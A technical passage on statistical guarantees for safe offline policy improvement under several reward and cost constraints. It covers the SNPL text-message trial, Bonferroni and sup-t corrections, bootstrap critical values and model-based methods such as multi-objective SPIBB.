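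### The SMS experiment

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. The trial assigned each of two treatments with probability 1/2 and measured user retention and the cost of sending messages. A new policy had to retain at least as many users as the baseline without raising costs by more than 50%. There were 2,949 candidate policies, of which the algorithm could select at most ten, and the total failure probability was 0.1. Cho and colleagues had about 13,000 observations for selection and certification. They resampled from these to create datasets of different sizes and ran each method 300 times.

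The evaluation compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over all 2,949 policies and with three data splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data to choose one policy and the rest to test it. With finite-sample bounds and 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, while no alternative did so in more than 34%. Its average gain in retention was 2.5 times that of the best alternative. With large-sample bounds and 1,000 observations, the share of runs in which SNPL returned a new policy was about 30 percentage points higher than the best alternative's.

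SNPL and Bonferroni never returned a bad policy, judged by estimates of the policies' true effects. With large-sample bounds and 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies that data splitting returned were bad. This figure counts only the runs that returned a new policy, so it does not by itself show that the method's failure probability exceeded δ.

The width of the finite-sample bounds explains SNPL's advantage over Bonferroni but not its advantage over data splitting. The width depends on the number of observations n only through L/n, where L is a logarithm that grows with the number of policies and outcomes. With two outcomes, L is 11.4 for Bonferroni's 2,949 policies, 5.9 for SNPL's ten, and 3.4 for a data split that tests one. Bonferroni therefore needs almost twice as much data as SNPL for the same width. Data splitting gives narrower bounds than SNPL even with a quarter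 of the observations set aside for selection. It performs worse because it tests only one policy, chosen using a small, noisy sample.

The comparison also put data splitting at an unnecessary disadvantage. It required the split methods to bound both outcomes jointly, although a single candidate chosen on separate data can be tested on each outcome at the full δ. Using the full δ would lower L from 3.4 to 2.7 and reduce the test data needed by 20%. This would probably not close the gap. The best alternative's detection rate was only about 0.2 at 8,000 observations and at most 0.34 at 12,000, so a 20% saving would raise it only modestly.

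### How much the selection learns

At the reported settings, SNPL's noise is so large that the selection is close to random. The allowance B is at least 2ξ/n, where ξ is 4 in this experiment because each treatment had probability 1/2. With η = 10 and ε = 0.1/√n, the scale of the noise added to each policy's bound is therefore at least

4Bη/ε ≥ 3,200/√n,

or about 29 with 12,000 observations. The true margins lie between −1 and 1, so the noise almost entirely hides the differences between policies. The noise does shrink as n grows, as Cho and colleagues point out, but reducing its scale to 0.01 would take about 100 billion observations.

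A nearly random choice of ten policies can still work well if many on the list are good. The company used most of its 1.2 million or so observations to build the list, which was roughly a Pareto frontier for retention and cost. Ten policies from such a list probably include one that can pass, and the correction for testing ten is much smaller than the correction for testing 2,949.

This would also explain where SNPL does worse than Bonferroni. With more data, Bonferroni's bounds become narrow enough to choose the best policy from the whole list, while SNPL must choose from what the SNPL paper calls "a random subset". With large-sample bounds and 4,000 observations, Bonferroni already gained more. The paper also reports a synthetic experiment with 1,000 observations, in which the policies' effects were larger relative to the noise and the list had not been refined on other data. The table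 gives the detection rate, followed by the average gain.

| Policies on the list | Split, 25% for selection | Bonferroni | SNPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 0.513, 0.051 | 0.543, 0.036 | 0.200, 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.513, 0.049 | 0.540, 0.043 | 0.226, 0.026 |
| 500 | 0.466, 0.046 | 0.626, 0.050 | 0.186, 0.021 |

SNPL's detection rate hardly changes with the length of the list. A random selection would behave the same way, because the chance that ten random policies include a good one depends on the share of good policies in the list, not their number. On the longest list, Bonferroni detects slightly more often than the split but gains less. Its wide bounds let it certify only policies well inside the limits, and these may not be the ones with the largest gains.

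If the selection is nearly random, an operator could get similar results by drawing ten policies at random before looking at the data. The draw would not depend on the data, so δ would need no stability correction. Long episodes would increase the noise further, because B grows with the largest possible importance weight, which was about a million in the second section's example of twenty decisions.

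Cho and colleagues exclude the 1.2 million observations that shaped the list from safe policy learning. These observations cannot certify a policy, but the operator could use them to rank all 2,949 policies, then test the policies in that order on the untouched 13,000 observations, each at the full δ, until one fails. This approach may be better because it would need neither added noise nor a correction for the length of the list, but the experiment did not include it, so its detection rate is unknown.

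## Joint bounds for correlated estimates

The union bound is wasteful when wrong bounds tend to occur on the same datasets. Let N again be the number of wrong bounds on a dataset. Then

Pr(N ≥ 1) = E[N] / E[N | N ≥ 1],

where the denominator is the average number of wrong bounds on those datasets that have any. For five bounds at level 0.01, E[N] is 0.05, and the union bound is exact only if the denominator is 1. If the five estimates are normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, a dataset with any wrong bound has about 2.3 of them on average. The probability of at least one wrong bound is then only 0.022, so the operator has used less than half of δ.

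### The sup-t method

The large-sample version of SNPL recovers the unused part with the sup-t method, named after the largest (supremum) of several t-statistics. For the five claims of the running example, the procedure that Cho and colleagues use has six steps:

1. Compute the estimates of all five margins for each safety episode, and average each one over the episodes.
2. Compute the 5 × 5 covariance matrix of the per-episode estimates, which records how much each margin varies and how the margins vary together.
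3. Simulate many normal vectors with mean zero and this covariance matrix. Each vector is an artificial set of five errors.
4. Divide each error in a vector by its standard deviation and keep the largest result, which is the worst overestimate.
5. Find the value c that this worst error exceeds in a fraction δ of the simulations.
6. Subtract c standard errors from each average.

All five bounds are correct exactly when no standardised error exceeds c, so the joint failure probability is δ if the errors follow the simulated distribution. The formula printed in the SNPL paper needs two corrections. It subtracts a negative quantile, which would raise the bounds, and multiplies by the variance instead of the standard deviation.

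The simulation takes little compute. *Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2017) uses 100,000 draws. In this example, that many draws would give a critical value with a standard error below 0.01.

The table shows the critical values for five one-sided claims at δ = 0.05 when every pair of estimates has the same correlation. The saving is the reduction in episodes compared with the equal split, which has a critical value of 2.326 and a width of 0.074. The last column gives the actual probability that at least one bound is wrong under the equal split.

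| Correlation | Sup-t critical value | Width | Saving in episodes | Joint failure probability, equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.319 | 0.073 | 0.7% | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 2.234 | 0.071 | 8% | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 1.967 | 0.062 | 28% | 0.022 |
| 1 | 1.645 | 0.052 | 50% | 0.010 |

The gain is small until the correlation is high. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, each standardised error is the sum of a common part, with standard deviation √ρ, and a separate part, with standard deviation √(1 − ρ). The separate parts make five bounds riskier than one. At a correlation of 0.9 they still have a standard deviation of 0.32, so the largest of the five errors remains well above the common part.

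The gain grows with the number of claims. For 20 claims with correlations of 0.9, the critical value falls from the equal split's 2.81 to 2.18, which saves 40% of the episodes. An HIV trial with 1,571 participants illustrates both effects. In *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons*, Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2025) first estimated how a two-drug treatment changed two kinds of immune cell count. The two estimates had a correlation of about 0.23, and the critical value was 2.23 for sup-t and 2.24 for Bonferroni. They then estimated the effect on one count as a smooth function of the patient's count at the start. At 50 points along this curve, where neighbouring estimates are nearly identical, the critical value was 2.80 for sup-t and 3.29 for Bonferroni. At 1,000 points, Bonferroni's rose to 4.06, while sup-t's stayed at about 2.80. The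 trial's critical values are two-sided, so they guard against errors in both directions.

Estimates for candidate policies that differ only slightly are correlated, like those for neighbouring points on such a curve. Suppose the previous section's ten candidates each have one doubtful claim 2.5 standard errors inside its limit, and every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9. If each candidate is tested at δ/10, the probability that at least one passes is 0.66, compared with 0.80 for a single candidate tested alone. Using the sup-t critical value of 2.08 instead of 2.576 raises the probability to 0.83, so testing ten similar candidates no longer lowers the chance of finding one that passes. SNPL also applies the method across policies, using a covariance matrix with a row for every pair of a selected policy and a protected outcome.

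The sup-t method is useful when the certificate must report a separate bound for every margin, or when several candidates share the safety data. It does not help decide whether to release a single fixed candidate, because the all-pass rule already tests each claim at a critical value of 1.645, and the sup-t critical value is never lower.

Sup-t gives the narrowest valid bounds of any method that subtracts the same number of standard errors from every estimate. An operator who cares much more about one margin than the others could do better by giving that margin's bound a larger share of δ. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller therefore defend sup-t as a default for readers with unknown priorities. They prove that, for two-sided intervals around normal estimates, it minimises the worst-case ratio of a reader's loss to the smallest loss that reader could have had.

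### Correlation from shared importance weights

In offline policy improvement, high correlation can arise even when the outcomes have nothing to do with each other, because the estimates share their importance weights. Let w be an episode's weight, with mean 1 and variance v, and let X₁ and X₂ be two of its returns. Suppose that the returns are independent of the weight and of each other, and that each has mean g and variance s². The mean of w² is 1 + v, so the covariance of the weighted returns is

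Cov(wX₁, wX₂) = (1 + v)g² − g² = vg².

Each weighted return has variance

Var(wX₁) = (1 + v)(g² + s²) − g² = vg² + (1 + v)s².

Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation:

ρ = vg² / ( vg² + (1 + v)s² ).

With v = 9, g = 0.5 and s = 0.2, this is 2.25/2.65, or 0.85. A weight variance of 9 is not extreme. It occurs in a one-decision problem when the candidate always takes an action that the baseline chose a tenth of the time. A tenth of the episodes then have weight 10, and the rest have weight 0.

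The correlation is high because both estimates use the same weights, which average to exactly 1 only in expectation. If the safety data happen to contain too many heavily weighted episodes, the average weight is above 1 and both estimated returns are too high. The formula gives the share of each estimate's variance that comes from this common error. This share depends on the ratio of g to s, so the correlation is highest when returns are large compared with their variation.

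Independence between weights and returns is a strong assumption because it implies that the candidate and the baseline earn the same. When the weights are 0 and 10, however, the formula holds without this assumption if g and s² are the mean and variance under the candidate. Correlated returns change the result only moderately. A correlation of 0.5 between X₁ and X₂ would raise ρ from 0.85 to 0.92.

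### Reward and cost errors in opposite directions

Whether this correlation helps depends on which errors the bounds guard against. An average weight above 1 overstates the reward margin and understates the cost margins, hence the negative dependence mentioned earlier. In the running example, the estimates are wR − R and d_i − wC_i, and the means and variances above imply that each cost margin has a correlation of −0.86 with the reward margin and 0.85 with every other cost margin.

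An operator with one reward claim and one cost claim therefore gains nothing from sup-t. The two bounds almost never fail together, so the critical value is 1.960, the same as for the equal split. Independent estimates would give a slightly lower value, 1.955. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller show that the sup-t critical value never exceeds the Šidák value, which assumes independent estimates, but their result is for two-sided intervals. A two-sided interval can fail in either direction, so strong correlation of either sign makes failures coincide. One-sided bounds fail together more often than independent ones only when the correlation between the margins is positive.

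With one reward and four costs, the sup-t critical value is 2.15, which saves 14% of the episodes because the four cost bounds tend to fail together. At this value, the reward bound fails with probability 0.016, and at least one cost bound fails with probability 0.034. In effect, the method splits δ between the reward and the costs, and the four costs share most of their part.

The simulation must use the correct sign for the cost estimate. Cho and colleagues define their procedure for lower bounds and explain in a footnote that adding the standard-error term, instead of subtracting it, gives the upper bound on messaging cost. Taken literally, this means using a critical value simulated for two lower bounds when one of the bounds is an upper bound. If the reward and cost estimates had a correlation of 0.85, that value would be 1.82, and at least one bound would be wrong with probability 0.068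 instead of 0.05. Changing the sign of the cost before computing the covariance matrix, as the running example does, avoids the error.

The operator can also reverse the correlation by weighting each cost's distance from its maximum. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the estimate of the cost margin becomes w(1 − C_i) − (1 − d_i). When the average weight is above 1, the estimates of the cost and reward margins are now both too high, so all five errors tend to occur together. With a mean cost of 0.5, the variance stays the same and the critical value falls from 2.15 to 2.03.

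That gain disappears when costs are usually low. Suppose the mean cost is 0.1, the standard deviation of the cost is 0.2 and v is still 9. The standard deviation is then 0.70 for the weighted cost and 2.77 for the weighted distance from the maximum, so the bound would be almost four times as wide. No correlation could make up for that, because it can lower the critical value from 2.326 to 1.645 at most. An earlier section recommended the same substitution because it prevents rare, heavily weighted harms from going unnoticed, and that protection may justify a wider bound even though a lower critical value does not.

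### Removing the shared error

Removing the shared error is usually better than exploiting it. A self-normalised estimator does this by dividing the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. If the average weight in the sample is 1.1, the numerator and denominator are both too high, and most of the error cancels.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that in large samples this is equivalent to subtracting the candidate's true value from each return before weighting it. The error of the estimate is then approximately the average of w(X − g). Under the assumptions above, two such errors are uncorrelated, and their variance falls from vg² + (1 + v)s² to (1 + v)s², or from 2.65 to 0.40. This is a reduction of 85%, equal to the old correlation of 0.85. An operator therefore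 needs 85% fewer episodes for the same width, whereas sup-t with five positively correlated estimates reduces the number by 24%. When the estimates are nearly uncorrelated, the equal split is almost exact, so sup-t can improve on it only slightly.

With self-normalisation, it also does not matter whether the operator weights a cost or its distance from the maximum, because the estimate of 1 − C is 1 minus the estimate of C. Self-normalisation also partly protects against underestimating the cost when rare harms are missing from the sample. In the earlier example with a cost limit of 0.55, plain weighting estimated a true cost of 0.60 as about 0.50 when the sample contained none of the rare harmful episodes. Those episodes account for a tenth of the expected total weight, so the self-normalised estimate would be 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, which is still too low but exceeds the limit.

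Self-normalising a weighted estimator introduces bias, which a confidence bound does not allow for. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports a difficult case in which self-normalising cut the variance from 313.7 to 6.5 but raised the squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0. The mean squared error fell by a factor of 30, but the resulting bias was about 0.8 of the estimator's standard deviation. If a bias of that size overstated a margin, a normal lower bound meant to fail 5% of the time would fail about 20% of the time.

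A fixed correction avoids the bias. The operator chooses a number β without using the safety data and estimates the return by

β + average of w(X − β).

This estimate is unbiased for any β, because the weights have mean 1. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, in large samples with bounded weights, the best β gives an error no larger than that of self-normalisation, and usually smaller. The best β is the covariance of w and wX divided by the variance of w, which equals g when weights and returns are independent. They suggest estimating it on separate parts of the data, and in offline policy improvement the learning data can be used for this. The estimate of β need not be exact. With β = 0.45 instead of 0.5, the variance is 0.42 instead of 0.40 and the correlation is only 0.05.

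Doubly robust estimators, which SNPL uses for its large-sample bounds, subtract a prediction for each state and action instead of one number. The variance formula in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the weights then multiply only the difference between the actual return and the prediction. The shared weights create little correlation if the predictions are good on average, but some of the common error remains if the predictions are systematically too low for two outcomes.

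Another shared error, from the random draw of cases, becomes more important. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) separates the variance of the estimator into three terms, one of which comes from this draw. For instance, a sample with too many severely ill patients may lower the estimated survival and raise the estimated rate of complications, making both margins look worse than they are. Such errors are positively correlated between reward and cost claims, so sup-t can help here. The effect is weaker when the reward claim compares two policies on the same patients, because much of the error cancels in the difference.

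### The joint ellipsoid

Another way to use the covariance matrix is to build one region for the whole vector of margins. Let m̂ be the vector of the five averages, m the vector of true margins and Σ the covariance matrix of the per-episode estimates. The 95% confidence ellipsoid contains every m for which

n (m̂ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m̂ − m) ≤ 11.07,

where 11.07 is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that if the true vector lies in this region, then for all weights a₁, …, a₅ at once,

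a₁m₁ + … + a₅m₅ ≥ a₁m̂₁ + … + a₅m̂₅ − 3.33 × SE,

where SE is the standard error of the estimated sum and 3.33 is the square root of 11.07.

A separate claim is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The ellipsoid's multiplier is then 3.33, compared with 2.326 for the equal split, so the ellipsoid needs about twice as many episodes to match the equal split's width. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller note that, at the usual significance levels, Bonferroni always gives narrower intervals for the separate parameters than the ellipsoid does. The ellipsoid is also hard to report because, as Zivich and colleagues point out, it cannot be summarised as a pair of limits for each parameter and is difficult to draw in more than two dimensions.

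It lets the operator choose the weights after seeing the data. A hospital committee that disagrees about how to weigh survival against side effects might try many weightings before choosing one, and the guarantee would still hold for that choice. If the committee had fixed the weighting in advance, it would be making only one claim and could use 1.645.

Bonferroni bounds also cover weighted sums if no weight is negative, because the same weighted sum of the lower bounds is a valid lower bound. Whether this bound is tighter than the ellipsoid's depends on the correlation between the errors. For the plain average of the five margins in the running example, averaging the Bonferroni bounds subtracts 0.074 at any correlation. The ellipsoid subtracts only 0.047 if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel in the average. At a correlation of 0.5 they cancel less, and the ellipsoid subtracts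 0.081. The two methods subtract the same amount at a correlation of about 0.36. For positive correlations, the ellipsoid therefore works best for such sums when the errors are nearly independent, while sup-t works well only when they are highly correlated.

The ellipsoid also covers weighted sums with negative weights, which an operator will rarely need because a larger margin is always better. Ruling them out lowers the multiplier from 3.33 to about 2.7 if the errors are independent. For other covariance matrices, the operator can find the multiplier by simulation.

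### Normal errors and the bootstrap

Sup-t and the ellipsoid both assume that the averages are jointly normal and that the sample gives a good estimate of their covariance matrix. For SNPL's doubly robust version, Cho and colleagues also assume that the outcome predictions are bounded and approach the truth as the data grow, and that outcomes keep some random variation whatever the treatment. They also require the data-collecting policy to give every action a fixed minimum probability, which limits the weights. The equal split with normal critical values assumes less, because it needs each average to be normal but does not use the correlations. *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025) mentions Bonferroni's need for only the variances as a possible advantage.

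Heavy-tailed weights can break both assumptions. A common measure is the effective sample size, n/(1 + v), roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would carry the same information. With v = 9, the 1,000 safety episodes count as roughly 100. If an episode has twenty independent decisions and the squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities averages 1.2 at each, then 1 + v is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and the effective sample size is about 26.

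A single episode with a very large weight can also distort the estimated correlations. Suppose that in 999 episodes the four cost estimates are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1, and that one further episode has such a large weight that all four of its estimates lie 50 below the average. This episode adds about 2.5 to every variance and covariance, which raises the estimated correlations from 0 to 0.71. The sup-t method then lowers the critical value, although the same episode makes the normal approximation poor. Under the equal split, the critical value would not change.

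Positive correlation also gives the equal split some protection against an inaccurate normal approximation. At a correlation of 0.85, at least one of its five bounds is wrong with probability 0.025, half of δ. In the earlier example with a skewness of −2, the failure probability of a bound at level 0.01 rose by a third. A similar increase would raise 0.025 to about 0.033, still below 0.05. Sup-t uses all of δ, so any increase pushes its failure probability above δ. An operator with a moderate number of episodes and a few very large weights may therefore prefer the equal split even though its bounds are wider.

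The bootstrap can estimate the critical value without assuming a normal distribution. It draws 1,000 episodes from the safety data with replacement and recomputes the five averages and their standard errors. It then calculates how many standard errors each average lies above its value in the original data, and records the largest of the five results. After many repetitions, the critical value is the number that a fraction δ of the recorded values exceed. Each draw must keep an episode's reward and costs together, or the correlations would be lost.

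The bootstrap errors must still behave like the real errors. In their *Supplementary Appendix* (2018), Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller prove that the bootstrap critical value approaches the sup-t value if the resampled estimates approach the correct joint normal distribution and the bootstrap standard errors are consistent. The proof covers only large samples. With fewer episodes, the bootstrap can pick up some of the skewness in the data, but no resampled dataset can contain a large weight or a rare harm that is missing from the log.

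A variant called the multiplier bootstrap keeps every episode. It subtracts the averages from each episode's vector of estimates, multiplies the result by an independent standard normal number, and adds up the products. According to *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012), this gives a good approximation to the distribution of the largest error even for high-dimensional vectors. For a given dataset, the sum divided by √n has exactly the normal distribution that SNPL's procedure simulates from the covariance matrix, so the two methods give the same critical value. The multiplier version is convenient when there are many claims because it doesn't form the covariance matrix, which would have almost 35 million entries for all 2,949 policies and two outcomes in the text-message experiment.

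### Finite-sample bounds that use correlation

Some methods adapt to correlation and hold at every sample size, but they need strong assumptions or very wide bounds. Arlot, Blanchard and Roquain (2007), in *Some nonasymptotic results on resampling in high dimension*, had brain imaging in mind, where an activity map may have 15,000 strongly dependent points and a study may have fewer than 100 maps. One of their bounds applies to data that are symmetric about their mean and never lie more than M away from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest of the k errors is less than

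(resampled average of the largest error) / A + 2M √( ln(1/δ) / n ),

where A is a constant close to 1 for random sign changes. To obtain the first term, the method centres the data, gives each observation a random sign and averages the largest resulting error over many repetitions. This term shrinks as the correlation rises and is zero if all the estimates are copies of each other. The second term does not depend on the number of claims.

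With only a few claims, the second term alone is larger than the amount the equal split subtracts. The running example has a range of 20, so M is at least 10 and the term is at least 1.09. The equal split subtracts 0.96 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.35 with the empirical Bernstein bound. Hoeffding's width for data with range 2M is 2M √(ln(k/δ)/(2n)), which is smaller than the second term whenever k is below 1/δ. At δ = 0.05, so with fewer than 20 claims, the method cannot give a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, however high the correlation.

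Arlot and colleagues obtain a tighter bound for normal data whose standard deviations have a known upper limit. In the running example, it gives a critical value of about 2.02 + 1.16√(1 − ρ), which is below the equal split's 2.326 only if the correlation ρ exceeds 0.93. An earlier version of the work, *Resampling-based confidence regions and multiple tests for a correlated random vector*, says that regions of this type seem too conservative in practice.

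Weighted returns are rarely symmetric because a few large weights produce a long tail on one side. *Improved Rademacher symmetrization through a Wasserstein based measure of asymmetry* (2016) removes the symmetry condition from the bound, but only for bounded data.

The joint region also has finite-sample versions. *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces* (2024) extends the empirical Bernstein inequality to averages of bounded vectors, and *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) constructs ellipsoids that are narrower in directions where the data vary less. Both require a known bound on the data, which can be in the millions for long episodes. An operator who needs a finite-sample guarantee for five separate margins will usually do better by first reducing the variance and range of the weighted estimates and then dividing δ equally among them.

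## One confidence set that covers every objective

The bounds so far concern particular numbers, such as the five margins of one candidate policy. A model-based method instead estimates the environment. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses these counts to build a confidence set, a collection of environments that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. If the set contains the true environment, any inequality that holds for every environment in the set also holds for the true one. The inequality can concern any policy and any objective, so an operator can derive thousands of bounds from one set without dividing δ among them.

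### From transition probabilities to returns

Write p(·|x, a) for the true probabilities of the next state after action a in state x, and p̂(·|x, a) for the frequencies in the log. The confidence set contains every p that satisfies, for each state-action pair,

|p(x₁|x, a) − p̂(x₁|x, a)| + |p(x₂|x, a) − p̂(x₂|x, a)| + … ≤ e(x, a),

where the sum runs over all possible next states and e(x, a) is an error term that shrinks as the log contains more visits to the pair.

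If an objective has known rewards whose total over the rest of an episode always lies between 0 and 1, replacing p̂ by p at a single decision changes the expected total by at most e/2, where e is the largest error term. The factor of one half appears because any probability removed from some states is added to others. Over an episode with T decisions, the change is at most Te/2. This bound holds for every policy and every objective on the same scale.

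The operator therefore does not need to hold out any safety data. In the running example, the algorithm could learn and certify on all 1,250 episodes and compare any number of candidates without a correction. The disadvantage is that the bounds are wide. With 20 decisions per episode, the error in the expected total may be as large as 10e, so an accuracy of 0.05 requires an error term of 0.005 for every pair.

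### Dividing δ between transitions and rewards

The rewards are usually unknown too, and estimating them adds further ways for the set to miss the true environment. In an appendix, Satija and colleagues work out the cost for d objectives. Let |X| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions and n the number of visits to a pair. Hoeffding's inequality gives the error terms

e_p = √( (2/n) ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ′ ) ) for the transition probabilities,

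e_r = √( (2/n) ln( 2|X||A|d / δ″ ) ) for the rewards, as a fraction of the largest possible reward.

All the transition errors are within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ′, and all the reward errors are within theirs with probability at least 1 − δ″. By the union bound, all the errors are within their limits simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ = δ′ + δ″.

The factor 2^|X| arises because the sum of absolute differences between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of states. There are 2^|X| such sets, and the union bound has to cover them all. The reward term needs only one event for each combination of state, action and objective.

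Satija and colleagues then use a single error term for both. Setting e_p = e_r gives 2^|X|/δ′ = d/δ″, so δ″ = dδ′2^(−|X|) and

δ = δ′ (1 + d·2^(−|X|)).

With 100 states, 17 objectives and δ′ = 0.1, the rewards add about 10⁻³⁰ to the failure probability. It would take 2¹⁰⁰ objectives to double δ. The table shows why for 100 states and four actions, with a failure probability of 0.1 in each row.

| Error term | Logarithm | Visits to each pair for an error of 0.1 |
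| --- | --- | --- |
| Transitions | 78.3 | 15,660 |
| Rewards, 1 objective | 9.0 | 1,797 |
| Rewards, 17 objectives | 11.8 | 2,364 |
| Transitions, if each action has only two possible next states | 10.4 | 2,075 |

Even with 17 objectives, the reward term is far smaller than the transition term. The last row applies when the operator can narrow the set. In the grid world that Satija and colleagues use for their simulations, the agent either moves to the intended cell or stays where it is. An operator who knew this could replace 2¹⁰⁰ with 2². With a total δ of 0.1 and equal error terms, the logarithm would then be 10.6 for one objective and 12.0 for 17, so the extra objectives would require 14% more data. Seventeen objectives would still need less than a sixth of the data that the wider set needs for one.

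The formulas also assume a fixed number of visits to each pair, but the actual number is random. A union bound over every possible count up to 10,000 would account for this and add 9.2 to each logarithm.

### Algorithms that collect their own data

The same reasoning appears in work on algorithms that can choose what to observe. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) assume that the reward and N costs are known, and they sample every state-action pair equally often to learn the transitions. They want a joint probability of at least 1 − δ that the policy's reward is close to the best possible and all its costs stay close to their limits. With |X| states, |A| actions and H steps per episode, the number of samples they need is proportional to ln(12(N + 2)|X||A|H/δ). For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, going from no constraints to four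 raises this logarithm from 15.2 to 16.3, or 7%.

Even that increase looks avoidable. It comes from a union bound over the reward and the costs, but the proof sketch derives the bound for each of them from the accuracy of the same transition probabilities. The number of constraints is a minor concern anyway, because the formula requires more than 130 trillion samples for the four constraints even at the largest error the theorem allows, about 0.1 on a total reward between 0 and 20.

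Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that learns by acting in an environment with unknown transitions and costs. It uses optimistic estimates of several rewards and pessimistic bounds on the costs. The guarantee is joint, so with high probability every policy the algorithm runs during learning keeps every expected cost within its limit. A second version explores before the user has chosen how to weigh the rewards, and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting without collecting more data. Both versions need to know in advance a policy that satisfies every constraint by some margin, and that policy's costs. An offline operator's baseline may not be such a policy.

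### Limits on departures from the baseline

Multi-objective SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), the model-based method of Satija and colleagues, uses the error terms to limit how far a new policy may depart from the baseline. The original single-objective method copied the baseline's action probabilities for every state-action pair with too few visits and allowed any change elsewhere. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced this threshold with a budget ε for each state, and Satija and colleagues build on that version.

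The algorithm alternates between evaluating its current policy in the estimated model and improving it. In each state x, it chooses the action probabilities with the highest estimated value, using the user's weights for the objectives, subject to two kinds of constraint:

Σ_a e(x, a) |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε,

Σ_a π(a|x) Adv_k(x, a) ≥ 0, for every objective k.

Here Adv_k(x, a) is the estimated advantage of action a, meaning how much more of objective k the agent would earn by taking a once and then following the baseline than by always following the baseline.

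Moving probability to or from a rarely tried action uses more of the budget. With 100 states, four actions and δ′ = 0.1, the error term is 0.125 for an action with 10,000 visits and 1.25 for one with 100 visits. If ε = 0.1, the algorithm can move a probability of 0.40 between two actions with 10,000 visits each, but only 0.07 from one of these to an action with 100 visits.

The advantage constraints protect each objective separately and also close a gap in the earlier theory. The guarantee of Nadjahi and colleagues requires a policy with no negative advantage over the baseline in any state, but their algorithms ensure this only for one round of improvement. For more rounds, they assumed that the expected error term at the next step is at most κ times the current one, with κ below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

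Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that this assumption can fail for any discount factor. In their counterexample, a state has one action, which leads to each of m final states with equal probability. The visits are split among the final states, so the average error term there is at least √m times as large as in the first state. With γ = 0.99, even two final states break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues restored the guarantee by imposing the advantage constraint explicitly, as multi-objective SPIBB does for every objective.

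### The loss that the guarantee allows

Proposition 3.1 of Satija and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value satisfies

v_k(π) − v_k(π_b) ≥ −ε v_max/(1 − γ)

for every objective k and every starting state, where v_max is the largest possible value. The guarantee therefore allows the new policy to be worse than the baseline on every objective.

The proof starts with the new policy's true advantage in any state, which is its estimated advantage plus an error. The second constraint keeps the estimated advantage at or above zero. If the baseline's estimated action values are accurate to within e(x, a)v_max, the size of the error is at most the sum of e(x, a)|π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)|v_max over the actions, which the budget limits to εv_max. Summing this maximum loss over all future steps, with discounting, gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

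This factor makes the bound very weak for long episodes. With γ = 0.99, as in the grid world, the allowed loss is 100εv_max. Two policies can differ by at most 2v_max, so the bound rules out nothing unless ε is below 0.02. In one set of simulations, Satija and colleagues fixed ε at 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, which gives allowed losses of 1, 10 and 100 times v_max. They counted any loss against the baseline as a failure, so the low failure rates are evidence that the method performs better than the proposition guarantees.

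The original SPIBB has a similar problem. Scholl and colleagues reproduce its formula, which implies that limiting the loss to a tenth of v_max in an environment with 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99 would take about 2.5 billion visits to each state-action pair whose probability the algorithm changes. They also found in their tests that the provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful.

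The wide transition set is also unnecessary for this guarantee, because the proof needs only accurate action values for the baseline, one set for each objective. Nadjahi and colleagues bound these with a smaller error term, whose logarithm is ln(2|X||A|/δ). Their formula is the one for an average of independent returns, which an action value computed from a model only resembles. If the formula is accurate, dividing δ among 17 objectives raises the logarithm from 9.0 to 11.8, far below the 78.3 of the transition set, which covers every policy. The allowed loss for the same policy would then be 61% smaller than with the transition set.

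When cost limits are fixed, as in the running example, Satija and colleagues suggest also bounding the baseline's value directly from the log, then adding the estimated improvement and subtracting the model error. The algorithm returns "No Solution Found" if the result does not meet the limit. Each cost needs its own bound on the baseline, so the operator has to divide part of δ among these bounds.

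### The sepsis experiment

In the intensive-care experiment from the first section, Satija and colleagues set δ to 1 and tuned only ε. A guarantee with δ = 1 holds with probability at least zero, so it is vacuous. However, the choice of δ hardly affects the policy, because changing δ multiplies every error term by the same factor, and multiplying ε by that factor cancels the change. With 752 states and 25 actions, the logarithm in the transition term is about 532 at δ = 1 and 535 at δ = 0.05. Any policy that the algorithm finds at δ = 1 therefore also satisfies the constraints at δ = 0.05 if ε is just 0.3% larger.

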